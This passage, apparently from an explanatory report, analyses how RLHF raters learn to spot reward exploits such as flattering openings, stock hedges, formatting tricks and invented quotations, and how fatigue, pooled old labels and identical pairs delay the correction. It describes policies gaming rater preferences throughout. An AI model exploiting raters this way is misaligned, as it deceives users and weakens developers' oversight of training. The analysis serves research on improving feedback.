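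Two readers who did not know the researchers' hypotheses then judged whether 303 short passages were written by a human or a machine. Some of the passages came from 2019, before language models were common in academic writing. The phrase roughly doubled the rate at which readers mistook the 2019 passages for machine writing, from 21% to 41% for the first reader and from 11% to 24% for the second.

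It did not make the readers better at identifying machine-written text. Among passages with the phrase, the first reader suspected 37% of those written by GPT models, a smaller share than of the human ones from 2019. The second suspected 43% of the GPT passages and 24% of the human ones, but Zamaraeva and colleagues conclude that neither reader told the two sources apart better than chance.

If raters like these supplied the comparisons, the reward model could learn to penalise "rather than" wherever it appears. This would count as a successful correction when measuring the lag, but it would also penalise the policy for every sentence where the contrast was useful.

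The same study has rare data on heavy exposure without feedback. Two of the authors each read 1,000 uses of the phrase and marked the ones that annoyed them. They found 11.5% and 8.3% of the 2026 uses annoying, but almost none of those from 2019. One reader felt increasingly irritated during the task, but the labels show no such trend. This reader marked 6%, 11%, 10%, 12% and 8% of uses as annoying in successive fifths of the task. The other reader's rate rose from 5% to 9%, which could be due to chance.

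A thousand exposures therefore barely changed these readers' judgements. Both were experienced reviewers, and the phrase had already bothered the research team in papers they reviewed, so the two readers may have done most of their adapting beforehand. They also rarely agreed on which uses were annoying, even though both clearly preferred the older papers, which suggests that two raters can be tired of the same exploit and still object to different responses.

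Zamaraeva and colleagues suggest that comparisons are badly suited to catching this kind of problem. Naming a stronger claim and then backing away from it can look careful and honest in a single response, but it becomes tiresome when repeated throughout a long text or across many texts. A rater who compares two short responses may see nothing wrong with either, and has to remember many earlier pairs to notice the pattern.

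### Fatigue

Long exposure can also make raters worse. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*, Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues (2026) followed three students who labelled 3,565 tweets in Setswana, a southern African language, as positive, negative or neutral. Agreement, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce, fell from 0.92 in the first batch to 0.60 in the seventh. The average run of identical labels also grew, from about 1.4 or 1.5 during training to between 1.7 and 1.9 in the last two batches, which may mean that the students were labelling with less thought.

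The best predictor of agreement was how far apart in time the students labelled the same tweet. Agreement was 0.98 when all three labelled it within a minute and 0.65 when more than a day separated the first label from the last. The later batches overlapped with deadlines and exam preparation, and the students spread the work over more days. Working faster does not seem to have caused the drop in agreement, because the students sped up most between the first two batches, when agreement was stable, and agreement dropped most sharply after their speed had levelled off.

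The figure of 0.98 looks suspiciously high. The three people stayed within a minute of one another for 901 tweets, so they may have been sitting together. If so, part of the later decline could be due to the end of these joint sessions.

Changes in agreement between raters can be hard to interpret. In the study of social influence, rising agreement was a sign of learning, and here falling agreement is a sign of fatigue. But agreement also falls when one rater learns to see through an exploit and the others don't, so a developer who monitors only agreement could mistake the most perceptive rater for the most careless one. Items with known answers would help separate the two cases, because a tired rater gets more of them wrong.

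Raters can improve with practice and then soon tire. *Can Humans Tell?* (2026), a study of machine-written news, found that participants couldn't reliably detect it overall, but reported that their accuracy improved over the first 15 to 20 judgements before fatigue set in. This result deserves caution because the published counts are inconsistent. If 1,054 participants each judged at least five texts, they should have made more than 5,000 judgements, but the study reports 2,318.

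In preference training, fatigue matters most when an exploit works on raters who only glance at a response. Checking a quotation takes time, and a tired rater is more likely to be swayed by a confident tone or a neat layout. The rater may still know about the exploit but stop looking for it. The rater could then penalise the exploit early in a shift and reward it later.

### Estimating how long recognition takes

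These findings can be combined into a rough estimate. If a rater judges n pairs a week, a share s of the pairs contains the exploit, and the rater needs N exposures to learn it, then the time to recognition in weeks is

T = N / (n × s)

If a paid rater judges 250 pairs a week and the exploit appears in 4% of them, the rater sees it 10 times a week and would need three weeks to learn an exploit that takes 30 exposures. These numbers are illustrative. The Czech participants improved over 17 trials, somewhat fewer than 30, but they received feedback every time and knew what they were looking for.

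The answer depends heavily on how common the exploit is and how much the person reads.

| Rater | Pairs a week | Share with the exploit | Exposures a week | Weeks to 30 exposures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paid, exploit still rare | 250 | 0.4% | 1 | 30 |
| Paid, exploit established | 250 | 4% | 10 | 3 |
| Paid, exploit very common | 250 | 40% | 100 | 0.3 |
| Occasional user | 20 | 4% | 0.8 | 37.5 |

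Exploits usually start rare and spread, so most of the learning comes late. If an exploit appears in 0.5% of pairs in the first week and its share doubles every week, a rater might see about 1, 3, 5, 10 and 20 examples in successive weeks, reaching a total of 30 during the fifth. By then the exploit is in 8% of pairs, sixteen times its original share, and about 70% of the rater's exposures have come in the last two weeks.

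Learning could take much longer than this estimate if feedback is missing. If a rater learns only from the mistakes they find out about, and they find out about one in ten, then 30 lessons require 300 exposures. At 10 exposures a week, this takes 30 weeks, provided the rater stays in the job that long. The rater may never learn to spot an exploit that looks convincing every time, such as a well-made false quotation.

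How much a rater's delay in learning to see through an exploit affects training depends on the update schedule. If Meta's annotators compared responses throughout one of its five-week cycles, a rater who needed three weeks to learn would have two weeks left to give corrected labels before the next model. With Anthropic's weekly updates in 2022, three updates would have passed before the rater's judgement changed, in a phase that lasted about five weeks. Cursor's five-hour cycle would run about 100 times in those three weeks. Unless a faster schedule also shows raters the exploit more often, it only adds policy updates before anyone objects.

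## Why stricter raters may not change the comparisons

When a rater changes their mind about an exploit, the change affects training only if it alters which response wins, and often it doesn't. Votes from a large public website show people becoming much harder to please while still picking the same winners. A rater who has turned against a trick also can't penalise it when both responses use it.

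### Harsher verdicts on unchanged models

On Chatbot Arena, a visitor writes a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models, and votes that one is better, that they tie, or that "both are bad". *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) used 1,260,967 of these votes, cast between May 2023 and August 2024, to test whether people's standards had changed. It included only votes on models that had stayed the same, either dated versions that vendors publish as fixed or models with published weights. This left 2,231 pairs of models.

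Comparing each pair only with itself over time kept the arrival of better models from affecting the result directly. Within a pair, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month; the average share was 17.1%. The share rose in all fourteen pairs that had at least 50 votes in both mid-2023 and 2024, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall.

The choice between the two answers changed much less. In 2024, when people cast 92% of the votes, "both are bad" rose by 1.91 points a month, or about 14 points over seven months, and votes for a winner fell by about as much. Among the votes that picked a winner, the stronger model's share showed no trend, and the margin of error allows a change of at most 1.9 points in either direction over the same seven months.

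In 2023, the stronger model's share dropped by as much as 9.4 points during the early months, when few people were voting on a small set of models, and it never fully recovered. The claim that rankings held steady therefore rests mainly on the 2024 votes.

Across the whole site, raters' standards rose roughly as much as the models improved. A typical model from August 2024 would be expected to score about 78% against one from May 2023, but the share of "both are bad" votes went from 19.4% in the first month to 20.6% in the last.

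### Did the voters change?

If people started asking harder questions, that seems to explain little of the trend. The trend fell only from 1.71 to 1.63 points a month when Chen and colleagues adjusted for the prompt's language, code, mathematics and seven measures of difficulty. It was 1.30 for easy English prompts with a single question.

A company could also have changed the settings of a supposedly fixed model. Hidden changes are less likely because the trend was 1.41 points for dated OpenAI and Anthropic versions and 1.16 for models whose answers had kept a stable length. Arena's voting page changed 56 times during the study, but the trend was still 1.03 points within the periods between changes. All 28 versions of the analysis showed a rise, which was statistically significant in all but one, based on relatively few votes.

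A change in who votes doesn't explain the result either. Among 24,508 voters active for at least a month, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.90 points a month within the same voter. Among voters who judged the same pair of models twice, more than a month apart, the rise was 2.30 points, though this figure comes from only 11,642 votes.

People who started voting later were also stricter from their first vote, which was 1.25 percentage points more likely to be "both are bad" for each month later they started. They had no earlier votes on record, so they probably formed their standards by using AI elsewhere. People did not vote more harshly just after seeing a strong model, so the change seems to build up slowly.

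Arena identifies voters by network address, so one "voter" may be several people sharing a connection, and a "newcomer" may be an old voter on a new network. The data also don't distinguish higher standards from closer reading, since someone who notices more mistakes will reject more answers even if their standards haven't changed. The voters were volunteers, and paid raters who follow written guidelines may drift more slowly.

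### Why general strictness cancels out

A short calculation shows what a reward model can learn from a stricter rater. Suppose R(x, y) is how much a rater used to value response y to prompt x. The rater now values every response c points less, and takes off a further e points if the response contains a particular exploit. The new value is

U(x, y) = R(x, y) − c − e·z(y)

where z(y) is 1 if the response contains the exploit and 0 if it doesn't. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the rater's choice depends only on the difference between the two values:

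U(x, y₀) − U(x, y₁) = R(x, y₀) − R(x, y₁) − e[z(y₀) − z(y₁)]

The general strictness c cancels out, so the comparisons come out the same however demanding the rater becomes. The penalty e remains only if exactly one response contains the exploit. If e is one point and the responses were evenly matched before the penalty, the one with the exploit now wins 27% of the time instead of 50%.

In the Arena figures, about 17 of every 100 votes on an average pair are "both are bad", 19 are ties and 64 are decisive, with 43 for the stronger model and 21 for the weaker. If "both are bad" votes rose to 25 and decisive votes fell to 56, the split would be about 37 to 19. The ratio would still be roughly two to one, so a reward model fitted to the decisive votes would learn about the same difference in scores.

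Developers have good reasons to rely on choices between responses. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) notes that these choices vary less from person to person than ratings do, though they are still subjective. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the training as contrastive, meaning that it learns from the comparison between responses and not from each response separately. These choices are useful because they are stable, but that stability also hides a general rise in raters' standards.

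Stricter raters would change other kinds of feedback, those that judge one response at a time, such as a thumbs-down or the rejection of an edit that Cursor's Tab model suggests. If users became stricter about everything, that model would learn to suggest fewer edits, but it wouldn't learn which of its habits had annoyed them.

### What the Arena votes leave open

The study doesn't rule out that raters adapt to exploits in ways that affect their choices. Its data contain no prompts or answers, so Chen and colleagues could not measure any particular exploit.

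A real change could also be too small to see in the overall figures. Suppose exactly one answer opens with flattery in 10% of decisive votes, and voters become 10 percentage points less likely to choose it. If the flattering answer always came from the stronger model, that model's overall share would fall by one percentage point, well within the margin of error. If the two models flattered equally often, the effects would cancel.

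Rater adaptation might explain part of the rise in "both are bad" votes. Voters who are tired of a habit that nearly all models share have no better option than to reject both answers. The votes alone aren't enough to distinguish this from a general rise in expectations.

A study of particular exploits needs the text of the responses. Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, had it for 137,293 votes on Compar:IA, a similar website run by the French government. They modelled the log of the odds that answer A beats answer B as

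s_A − s_B + γ₁Δ₁ + γ₂Δ₂ + …

where s_A and s_B are the general strengths of the two models, each Δ is the difference between the answers in one feature, such as length or the amount of bold text, and each γ is the weight voters give to that feature. An answer with one standard deviation more bold text than its rival had 19% higher odds of winning, after adjusting for the models and other formatting. Adjusting for length and language as well reduced this to 11%.

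The formatting model's estimated advantage for bold text was only 7.4% in conversations with several turns, compared with 30.1% after a single turn. Voters may discount formatting once they have read more of what a model writes. But people choose whether to continue a conversation, and those who do may have different questions or habits. Bold text may also help readers, so it isn't necessarily an exploit.

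Estimating γ separately for each month would show whether voters were turning against a feature. The French data couldn't show whether the same people had changed, because they have no voter identifiers. Measuring rater adaptation in votes would take both identifiers and text, and the Arena data have no text.

### When both responses contain the exploit

Even a rater who recognises an exploit every time needs a pair in which only one response uses it. If the policy uses the exploit in a share p of its responses and a rater compares two independent samples, the first response alone contains it with probability p(1 − p), and so does the second alone. The share of pairs that can count against the exploit is therefore

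2p(1 − p)

The last column of the table applies this to a rater who judges 250 pairs a week.

| Share of responses with the exploit | Neither response has it | Exactly one has it | Both have it | Usable pairs a week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 96% | 3.9% | 0.04% | 10 |
| 10% | 81% | 18% | 1% | 45 |
| 50% | 25% | 50% | 25% | 125 |
| 80% | 4% | 32% | 64% | 80 |
| 95% | 0.25% | 9.5% | 90.25% | 24 |

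A rater's changed judgement has the most effect while the exploit is spreading, but raters learn from exposure and get most of it after the exploit is already common. By the time an exploit is in 95% of responses, a rater sees it in almost every pair but can penalise it in fewer than one in ten, because both responses usually contain it. A developer with hundreds of raters would still collect thousands of usable comparisons and could correct the exploit, but each rater would contribute much less.

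Raters can have little time to object before pairs that differ in the habit become rare. In the counselling experiment, the "Okay" opening reached 60% of replies. At that rate, 48% of pairs would still have one reply with the opening and one without. If another training run took the habit to 95% before raters objected, that share would fall to 9.5%.

The formula also overestimates the share of usable pairs, because it assumes the exploit is equally likely on every prompt. If its frequency varies between prompts with variance V, the share falls to 2p(1 − p) − 2V. In the extreme case, a policy might flatter everyone who shares their own writing and nobody else. If half the prompts included the user's own writing, half of all responses would contain flattery, but no pair would contain both a flattering response and a plain one.

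Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, found this problem in practice, though they studied values rather than exploits. Someone who writes to a chatbot about a loss might want religious comfort or secular advice. If the model offers only secular advice, comparing its answers can't reveal a preference for religious comfort. The researchers surveyed 15,000 people in five countries, who varied widely in the values they preferred. They then had 21 models answer the same prompts, four times each. On average, only 15% of these sets of four contained at least one answer that leaned towards traditional values.

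Mixing models did not solve the problem. Standard training methods still struggled to learn preferences for the neglected values when trained on prompts from PRISM, an existing collection of human preferences with responses from 21 models. Models from different companies can share the same defaults, and they could also share exploits.

### Llama 2's fading preferences

The data Meta collected for Llama 2 (2023) are an early example of comparisons becoming less decisive. Raters chose one of two responses and then rated it significantly better, better, slightly better, or "negligibly better/ unsure". Touvron and colleagues report that over 14 weekly batches, the share of "negligibly better" ratings grew dramatically while the share of "significantly better" ratings fell.

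They attribute this to the models improving, which meant that raters more often had to choose between two equally good responses. This is plausible, but new raters also joined, conversations grew longer, and Meta had asked for progressively harder prompts. The scale records only the difference between two responses, so a rater who found both excellent would have given the same rating as one who was tired of the same flaw in both.

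The reward model learned little from these close calls. On helpfulness comparisons, it agreed with the raters 80.7% of the time when they had found one response significantly better, but only 54.7% of the time, barely better than guessing, when the difference was negligible. Meta also trained it to score the two responses further apart when raters had a strong preference, and required no extra gap when the preference was negligible. A rater who had come to dislike an exploit, but only enough to tip a close comparison, would therefore have supplied the weakest kind of label.

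To keep the responses varied, Meta had already drawn the two responses in each pair from different versions of the model and varied how random the sampling was. The raters' preferences still grew weaker.

Something similar happens when a model judges its own responses. In *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025), Wang, Wang and colleagues trained an eight-billion-parameter Llama model this way for four rounds, and the gap in quality between the preferred and rejected responses shrank by a factor of nine. They used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which needs no reward model. Each DPO update depends on the difference between the two responses, and the researchers prove that the update shrinks to zero as the model's internal representations of them converge. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) likewise finds no learning signal when preferred and rejected responses come from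 the same distribution.

### Making the responses differ

A developer can restore the contrast by taking the second response from another model. If the exploit appears in a share p of the policy's responses and a share q of the other model's, the share of usable pairs is p(1 − q) + q(1 − p). With p at 95%, 93% of pairs are usable if the other model is an old checkpoint that uses the exploit 2% of the time, but only 14% are usable if it is a rival model that uses the exploit 90% of the time.

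Wang and colleagues used old responses to keep their training signal from disappearing. They used the initial model's response as the rejected one whenever it scored below the current model's worst response, and they trained a temporary next version of the model to find better preferred responses. The win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark for following instructions, was 29.4%, compared with 19.7% for ordinary self-judging. That gain comes from both changes together. The experiment doesn't show how raters would treat an exploit, since the model was the judge.

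Old checkpoints have a drawback for removing an exploit, because their responses are usually worse in other ways. Suppose the new response is two points better apart from the exploit, and the rater takes one point off for the exploit. The new response then wins 73% of the time instead of 88%, so the response with the exploit is still preferred in most pairs.

Training a policy directly on old-against-new pairs could backfire. *DCRM* (2025) compared models before and after preference training and found that their outputs had changed in much the same ways as the preferred responses differed from the rejected ones. The policy might therefore learn more of the exploit along with the real improvements. To separate the two, the data would also need pairs that differ in quality but not in the exploit.

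A cleaner method is to get contrasting responses from one model. Zhang and colleagues asked a model to write four responses at once that "represent diverse values", without naming the values. The share of sets with a traditional answer rose from 15% to 60%, and training on such sets worked much better than training on the mixture of responses from 21 models.

For exploits, a developer could ask for the same answer with and without praise, so that every pair is usable and the content stays constant. Zilinskas and colleagues recommend a similar experiment for formatting. The developer must already suspect which feature to vary, though a broad instruction such as "vary the tone" may reveal some unexpected ones.

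### Asking whether either response is acceptable

When nearly every response contains the exploit, it may be simpler to let raters reject both. Chen and colleagues suggest having raters choose a winner in every comparison and separately mark whether each answer is acceptable. At a prevalence of 95%, both answers contain the exploit in nine out of ten pairs, and the separate marks would let raters object to it when their choice of winner can't.

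Meta did something close to this for safety in Llama 2. In the safety data, both responses were unsafe in 35% of pairs, both were safe in 47%, and only the preferred one was safe in 18%. Touvron and colleagues tested an extra training term that taught the safety reward model to tell safe responses from unsafe ones. With this term, the model caught 90.4% of unsafe responses at a fixed threshold, up from 73.0%, while its accuracy on comparisons rose only from 63.7% to 64.5%. A separate label should help most with setting the point at which a response becomes unacceptable, because comparisons determine only the differences between scores.

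Verdicts on single responses drift, as the Arena votes show. An answer that raters accepted one year may fail the next year's standard, and a developer who pools the labels would treat the two verdicts as a disagreement about quality.

Chen and colleagues tested a correction that uses unchanged models as a reference. They took 18 models with many votes and found that "both are bad" votes had risen significantly for 17 of them, by an average of 1.40 points a month across all 18. For each model, they estimated the monthly change from pairs that did not include it and subtracted this from the model's own results. The average trend fell to 0.19 points. Most of the drift was therefore common to all the models, so votes on some of them could correct the results for others.

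A training team could do the same by including a fixed set of prompts and responses in every batch. This would be a stricter test than the Arena one, in which the models stayed the same but the prompts changed. If the raters' acceptance rate fell by 5 points for the fixed responses and 20 points for flattering ones, about 15 points of the 20-point drop would be specific to flattery.

The fixed responses must not contain the exploit. If they did, raters would come to rate them lower too, and the correction would subtract the change it was meant to reveal. The Arena correction has the same problem. If voters had grown tired of a habit that all the models shared, the correction would have removed that change too.

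## How older labels dilute a changed judgement

Suppose a rater has learned to recognise an exploit and, when only one response in a pair uses it, now picks the other. These new choices are added to a dataset of comparisons made while the exploit still worked. A reward model fitted to the whole dataset learns an average of the old and new preferences, so it can keep rewarding the exploit long after every rater has learned to reject it.

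### What a mixed pool teaches the reward model

Take only the usable pairs, those in which exactly one response contains the exploit, and assume that the two responses are otherwise equally good. Before adapting, raters choose the response with the exploit 70% of the time. After adapting, they choose it 30% of the time. If a is the share of these labels that come from adapted raters, the exploit wins this share of the pool:

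P = 0.7(1 − a) + 0.3a = 0.7 − 0.4a

Under the Bradley-Terry model, the exploit's best-fitting reward advantage is log[P / (1 − P)], where P is the share of pooled comparisons it wins. With no labels from adapted raters, P is 0.7 and the advantage is 0.85. When adapted raters supply 20% of the labels, P is still 0.62 and the advantage falls only to 0.49. The advantage reaches zero when they supply half the labels, and the reward model penalises the exploit only beyond that point.

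Now suppose that labels arrive in equal weekly batches and that all the raters adapt just after batch 10.

| Latest batch | Labels from adapted raters | Exploit wins | Fitted advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0% | 70% | 0.85 |
| 12 | 17% | 63% | 0.55 |
| 15 | 33% | 57% | 0.27 |
| 20 | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| 30 | 67% | 43% | −0.27 |
| 100 | 90% | 34% | −0.66 |

A reward model fitted only to new labels would penalise the exploit from batch 11. The model fitted to the pooled labels penalises it from batch 21, so pooling adds ten weeks to the lag. In this symmetrical case, the raters need as many batches to cancel their old labels as they took to produce them.

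A weaker change in judgement takes longer to remove the exploit's advantage. If adapted raters still chose the exploit 45% of the time, its advantage would disappear only at batch 50, when they had supplied 80% of the labels. If only one rater in ten adapted, raters would still choose the exploit 66% of the time in each new batch, so its share of the pooled labels would never fall below 66%.

A smaller advantage reduces how often the policy uses the exploit, but perhaps not by much. If training fully optimises the reward with its KL penalty, the odds that the policy uses the exploit are the starting model's odds multiplied by exp(advantage/β). With β at 0.1 and a starting model that uses the exploit in 1% of responses, an advantage of 0.85 raises that share to 98%, and an advantage of 0.49 still raises it to 57%. Real runs usually stop well short of this optimum, but the share moves in the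 same direction.

If the exploit had zero advantage, a policy restarted from the original model would go back to using it 1% of the time. If training instead continued from the previous round's policy, with the KL penalty measured from there, it would not reduce the policy's use of the exploit.

### When dilution is milder or worse

Only usable pairs count, so dilution is mild if the exploit is rare in the older batches. Suppose it appears in 2%, 10% and 50% of responses in batches 8, 9 and 10, and almost never before. If raters compare two independent samples from the policy, the usable pairs from all three batches add up to about 72% of one batch. If the raters adapt after batch 10 and the exploit stays at 50%, half the pairs in each new batch are usable, and the reward model penalises the exploit from batch 12.

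A short delay in the raters' adaptation can postpone the penalty by much longer. If the exploit spreads to 80% of responses in batch 11 and 95% in batch 12 before the raters adapt, the old usable pairs add up to 113% of a batch, while each later batch contributes only 9.5%. The raters then need twelve more batches to outweigh their old labels, so adapting two weeks later postpones the penalty from batch 12 to batch 24.

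Older labels dilute a changed judgement less when batches grow over time. The last of Llama 2's 14 weekly batches contained about 18% of all its comparisons, compared with 7% if the batches had been equal. If raters had changed their judgement in the final week, the change would have carried more than twice as much weight as it would have with equal batches.

The example also treats the exploit as a single feature with a single reward. A large reward model might learn that raters liked flattering openings in an early policy's clumsy answers but dislike them in a later policy's polished ones. That would weaken the dilution if old and new responses differ enough for the model to distinguish them.

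### What Llama 3 kept and what it dropped

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta trained the reward model in each round on all the preference data available at the time, but used mainly the latest batches for direct preference optimisation (DPO). Its stated reason was policy drift. The best models from previous rounds had written the responses in the latest batches, so those responses were closer to what the current policy would write. Meta did not present the choice as a response to changing raters, but it would also have reduced the influence of their older judgements on DPO.

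The older labels still influenced the policy through the reward model. For each prompt, Meta typically sampled 10 to 30 responses from its latest model and used the reward model to select the best one. It then trained the next model to imitate the selected responses before applying DPO. If raters had begun to penalize an exploit in the latest batch, the imitation stage could have taught it to the policy again just before DPO trained against it.

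Meta's filters could also have removed some of the raters' objections. For both the reward model and DPO, Meta kept only pairs in which the rater had called one response "better" or "significantly better". If a rater had come to dislike an exploit only slightly, the filters would have dropped that preference from the training data for both.

Annotators could edit the response they chose, which gave them a way to object that a plain comparison lacks. Meta ranked the edited version above the chosen one and the chosen one above the rejected one. If both responses opened with the same empty praise, an annotator could delete it from the better one, and the edited and unedited versions would form a pair that favored leaving the praise out.

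Meta also corrected some habits without waiting for comparisons to change. It found too many emojis, exclamation points and apologies in the data from early rounds, so it removed or modified examples by rule and limited the share containing phrases such as "I'm sorry". Such rules can take effect in the next training run, no matter how many old labels favour the habit.

### The case for keeping every label

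The most direct evidence for pooling comes from the four-round simulation by Wolf and colleagues. In each round, a gold model with seven billion parameters labelled pairs of responses to 1,000 instructions. The policy had 410 million parameters, and most of the reward models had 70 million. Nearly every configuration ran with eight random seeds.

The researchers compared reward models fitted to the latest round's labels only, to all labels so far, and to a sample from every round totalling the size of a single round. Using all the labels gave the highest gold scores, especially at KL divergences between 50 and 200, and the advantage was already visible in the second round.

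The fixed-size sample did only slightly better than the latest labels alone, which suggests that pooling helped mainly by supplying more data. By round 4, the pool contained four times as many labels as either alternative. Wolf and colleagues connect the result to the earlier finding that larger data sets reduce overoptimisation. A developer with hundreds of thousands of recent comparisons might therefore lose much less by dropping old ones than this experiment suggests.

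At first, averaging the scores or weights of old reward models, instead of pooling old labels, did about as well as using the newest model alone. With reward models of 160 million parameters, averaging the scores or taking the lowest score for each response came close to pooled labels by the fourth round. Combining models would be an awkward substitute when raters' judgement has changed, because an average of ten old models and one new one includes the old approval of an exploit ten times.

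The starting point of each round's policy also mattered. Wolf and colleagues tried three:

- Restarting from the original supervised model was the most reliable, because each round discarded whatever habits the last had taught.
- Continuing from the latest policy was the least reliable. The policy overoptimised again in the second round, its responses became less varied, and its average gold score did not rise above zero in rounds 3 and 4.
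- Starting from a blend of the latest policy and the one it had started from gave steady improvement, but could not rescue the runs that had overoptimised badly.

A late correction is therefore worth more when the policy restarts each round.

A second simulation shows the danger of discarding old labels more clearly. In *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026) trained a small reward model alongside a policy that chose points in a ten-dimensional space, where a known formula gave each point's true value. Five new labelled points arrived at each of 4,000 steps. Keeping only the last 1, 50 or 500 points did not consistently stop the policy from exploiting the reward model's errors, but keeping the full history brought the policy close to the true optimum.

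The reward model in that test was deliberately small, with two layers of 32 units. When Gauthier and colleagues used two layers of 256 units instead, the failure largely disappeared, even with a memory of 50 points. But a larger network does not prevent dilution, because it can fit the average of two contradictory sets of labels as accurately as a small one can.

Both simulations use a fixed standard of judgement, so an old label is always as correct as a new one. The experiments measure the benefit to developers of keeping old labels but not the harm, which arises only when raters would now reverse some of those labels.

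Keeping older labels dilutes a changed judgement, but discarding them can remove useful evidence. Suppose raters rejected false quotations in batches 1 to 5 and the policy stopped writing them. Later batches contain no false quotations, so they provide no evidence against them. A developer who discards the early batches to remove outdated approval for flattery also discards the labels that trained the reward model to penalise false quotations.

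### Giving old labels less weight

A compromise is to keep old labels but let them count for less. Son, Bankes and colleagues (2024), in *Right Now, Wrong Then*, attach a time step to every comparison and multiply its contribution to the training loss by

γ^(T − t − 1)

where T is the present, t is when the rater made the comparison, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. The newest labels have a weight of 1. With γ at 0.9, labels one step older count for 90%, those two steps older for 81%, and so on.

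Applied to the weekly example, even a mild discount shortens the wait considerably.

| γ per week | First batch after which the exploit is penalised | Weight of labels 20 weeks older than the newest |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no discount) | 21 | 100% |
| 0.95 | 17 | 36% |
| 0.9 | 15 | 12% |
| 0.8 | 13 | 1% |
| 0 (latest batch only) | 11 | 0% |

Discounting also preserves earlier lessons better than the last column might suggest, because weight matters most where labels conflict. If the only labels about false quotations are 20 weeks old, discounting reduces all their weights by the same factor. They still favor the same responses, and no newer labels contradict them. Noise and the rest of the training data overwhelm them only when their weight becomes very small, whereas a strict cutoff removes them completely.

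Son and colleagues tested the discounting method with DPO on a seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 model. They simulated a change of mind over 100 time steps by labelling earlier comparisons with one reward model and later ones with another. Ordinary DPO treated the disagreement as noise. When the switch came late and reversed nearly all the preferences, it learned the old preferences, because most of the data still reflected them. It was up to 20% less accurate on the new preferences than the discounted version. When preferences shifted gradually, the discounted version led by more than 10% on one data set. Without any shift, the two did equally well.

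In a smaller synthetic test, a sliding window that dropped all labels from before a cutoff reached about the same final accuracy as discounting, but needed more training steps. Son and colleagues say discounting needed fewer steps because it still uses information from older labels.

These changes were much larger than most cases of rater adaptation. In the test that switched between two general reward models, discounting brought no clear advantage until more than 70% of the preferences reversed. An exploit might affect only 5% of comparisons, and discounting all the older labels to correct those would weaken the other 95%, which may be as accurate as ever. It would make more sense to discount only the usable pairs for that exploit, if the developer can identify them.

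Choosing the discount is difficult too. In one set of experiments, Son and colleagues calculated γ from the date of the switch, which a developer would not know. Their theoretical analysis recommends

γ = 1 − √(B / (dT))

where B is a limit on the total change in preferences, d is the number of parameters in a simplified policy, and T is the number of time steps. More change calls for heavier discounting, but the developer must estimate B in advance.

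In the same analysis, the guaranteed limit on the policy's shortfall shrinks more slowly with added data when preferences change. It shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/4), where n is the number of comparisons, compared with n^(−1/2) for standard methods that assume fixed preferences. Sixteen times as many labels would halve the limit under changing preferences and cut it to a quarter under fixed ones. These are worst-case guarantees, so actual results may be better.

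A method from Gauthier and colleagues could speed up a correction without discarding anything. The simplest version adds to each response's reward a multiple of the change in its score since the previous reward model. In the weekly example, the exploit's advantage drops by 0.17, from 0.85 to 0.68, after the first adapted batch. Adding five times that change gives −0.16, so the policy would face a penalty in batch 11 instead of batch 21. The method would also magnify random fluctuations.

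The method was designed to stop a policy from exploiting reward model errors, not to follow changing raters, and it was tested with a fixed language model as judge. On 817 questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark of common misconceptions, a one-billion-parameter policy trained with the method won 242 comparisons against standard training, lost 201 and tied 374. The advantage is small, and because the judge was fixed, the test does not show how the method would handle raters who change their minds.

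### Relabelling old pairs

A developer who knows which exploit the raters have learned to recognise can ask them to judge the old pairs again. This takes fewer labels than collecting new pairs, because each relabelled pair removes an outdated label and adds a current one. Suppose the pool holds 1,000 usable labels from before adaptation and 250 from after, the 20% case in the example. Reducing the exploit's advantage to zero would take 750 labels on new pairs but only 375 on old ones. Relabelling all 1,000 old pairs would bring it to −0.85.

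The right pairs are hard to find. A text search can find "rather than" or an opening compliment, but a person has to check whether a statistic is invented. The raters must also have adapted already, or they will confirm the old labels.

Some reversals will have nothing to do with adaptation. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) examined two data sets of human preference scores, PRISM and PluriHarms, and found that the typical annotator routinely scored similar prompts inconsistently. A developer should therefore include old pairs that lack the exploit as a control. If raters reverse 15% of the control pairs and 45% of the exploit pairs, roughly 30 of those 45 percentage points may reflect adaptation. If raters have adapted, their reversals on the exploit pairs should also run mostly from choosing the exploit to rejecting it.

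*Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) makes a related case for collecting longitudinal data from the same people, because a single snapshot of preferences cannot show whether those preferences are changing. Relabelling provides such data as a by-product. Relabelling a small random sample in every round would be worthwhile even before anyone suspects a particular exploit, since a cluster of reversals in the same direction could be the first sign of one.

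### Recording when and by whom

Discounting needs a date for each label, and selective relabelling works better with a record of who made it, but the usual format for comparisons includes neither. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) lists further conditions that could affect a judgement, including what the rater had already seen, time on task, breaks and workload. It points out that the standard method treats every label as a noisy sample of one stable preference. Under that assumption, more labels bring the estimate closer to the preference. In the dilution example there is no such preference. Some raters choose the exploit 70% of the time and others 30%, so the pooled rate of 62% doesn't describe any of them.

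A label's date is also only a rough guide to whether the rater had adapted. One rater may recognise an exploit in week 3 and another in week 12, so discounting labels by date would reduce the weight of the first rater's informed labels from week 4 as much as the second rater's naive ones from the same week. The number of times each rater had already seen the exploit would be a better guide, and a developer could reconstruct it later from rater identifiers, dates and the text of the responses.

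Showing the model the date may not be enough. Son and colleagues added the time step to the prompt, hoping that DPO would learn which preferences were current. In their test, opinions drifted gradually from those of one country to those of another. DPO reached about 55% accuracy with or without the time step, while discounting reached more than 60%.

### Updating the reward model continuously

A developer can adjust the reward model slightly after each batch instead of refitting it from scratch. Asghari and colleagues tested both approaches. Their periodic schedule trained a new reward model each round on all the choices so far, while their online schedule kept adjusting the existing one. With online updates, new choices affect the model immediately, and old ones matter only through what it has already learned. This should weaken the influence of outdated approval faster than pooling does,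 but the experiment couldn't test this because its simulated rater's preferences never changed.

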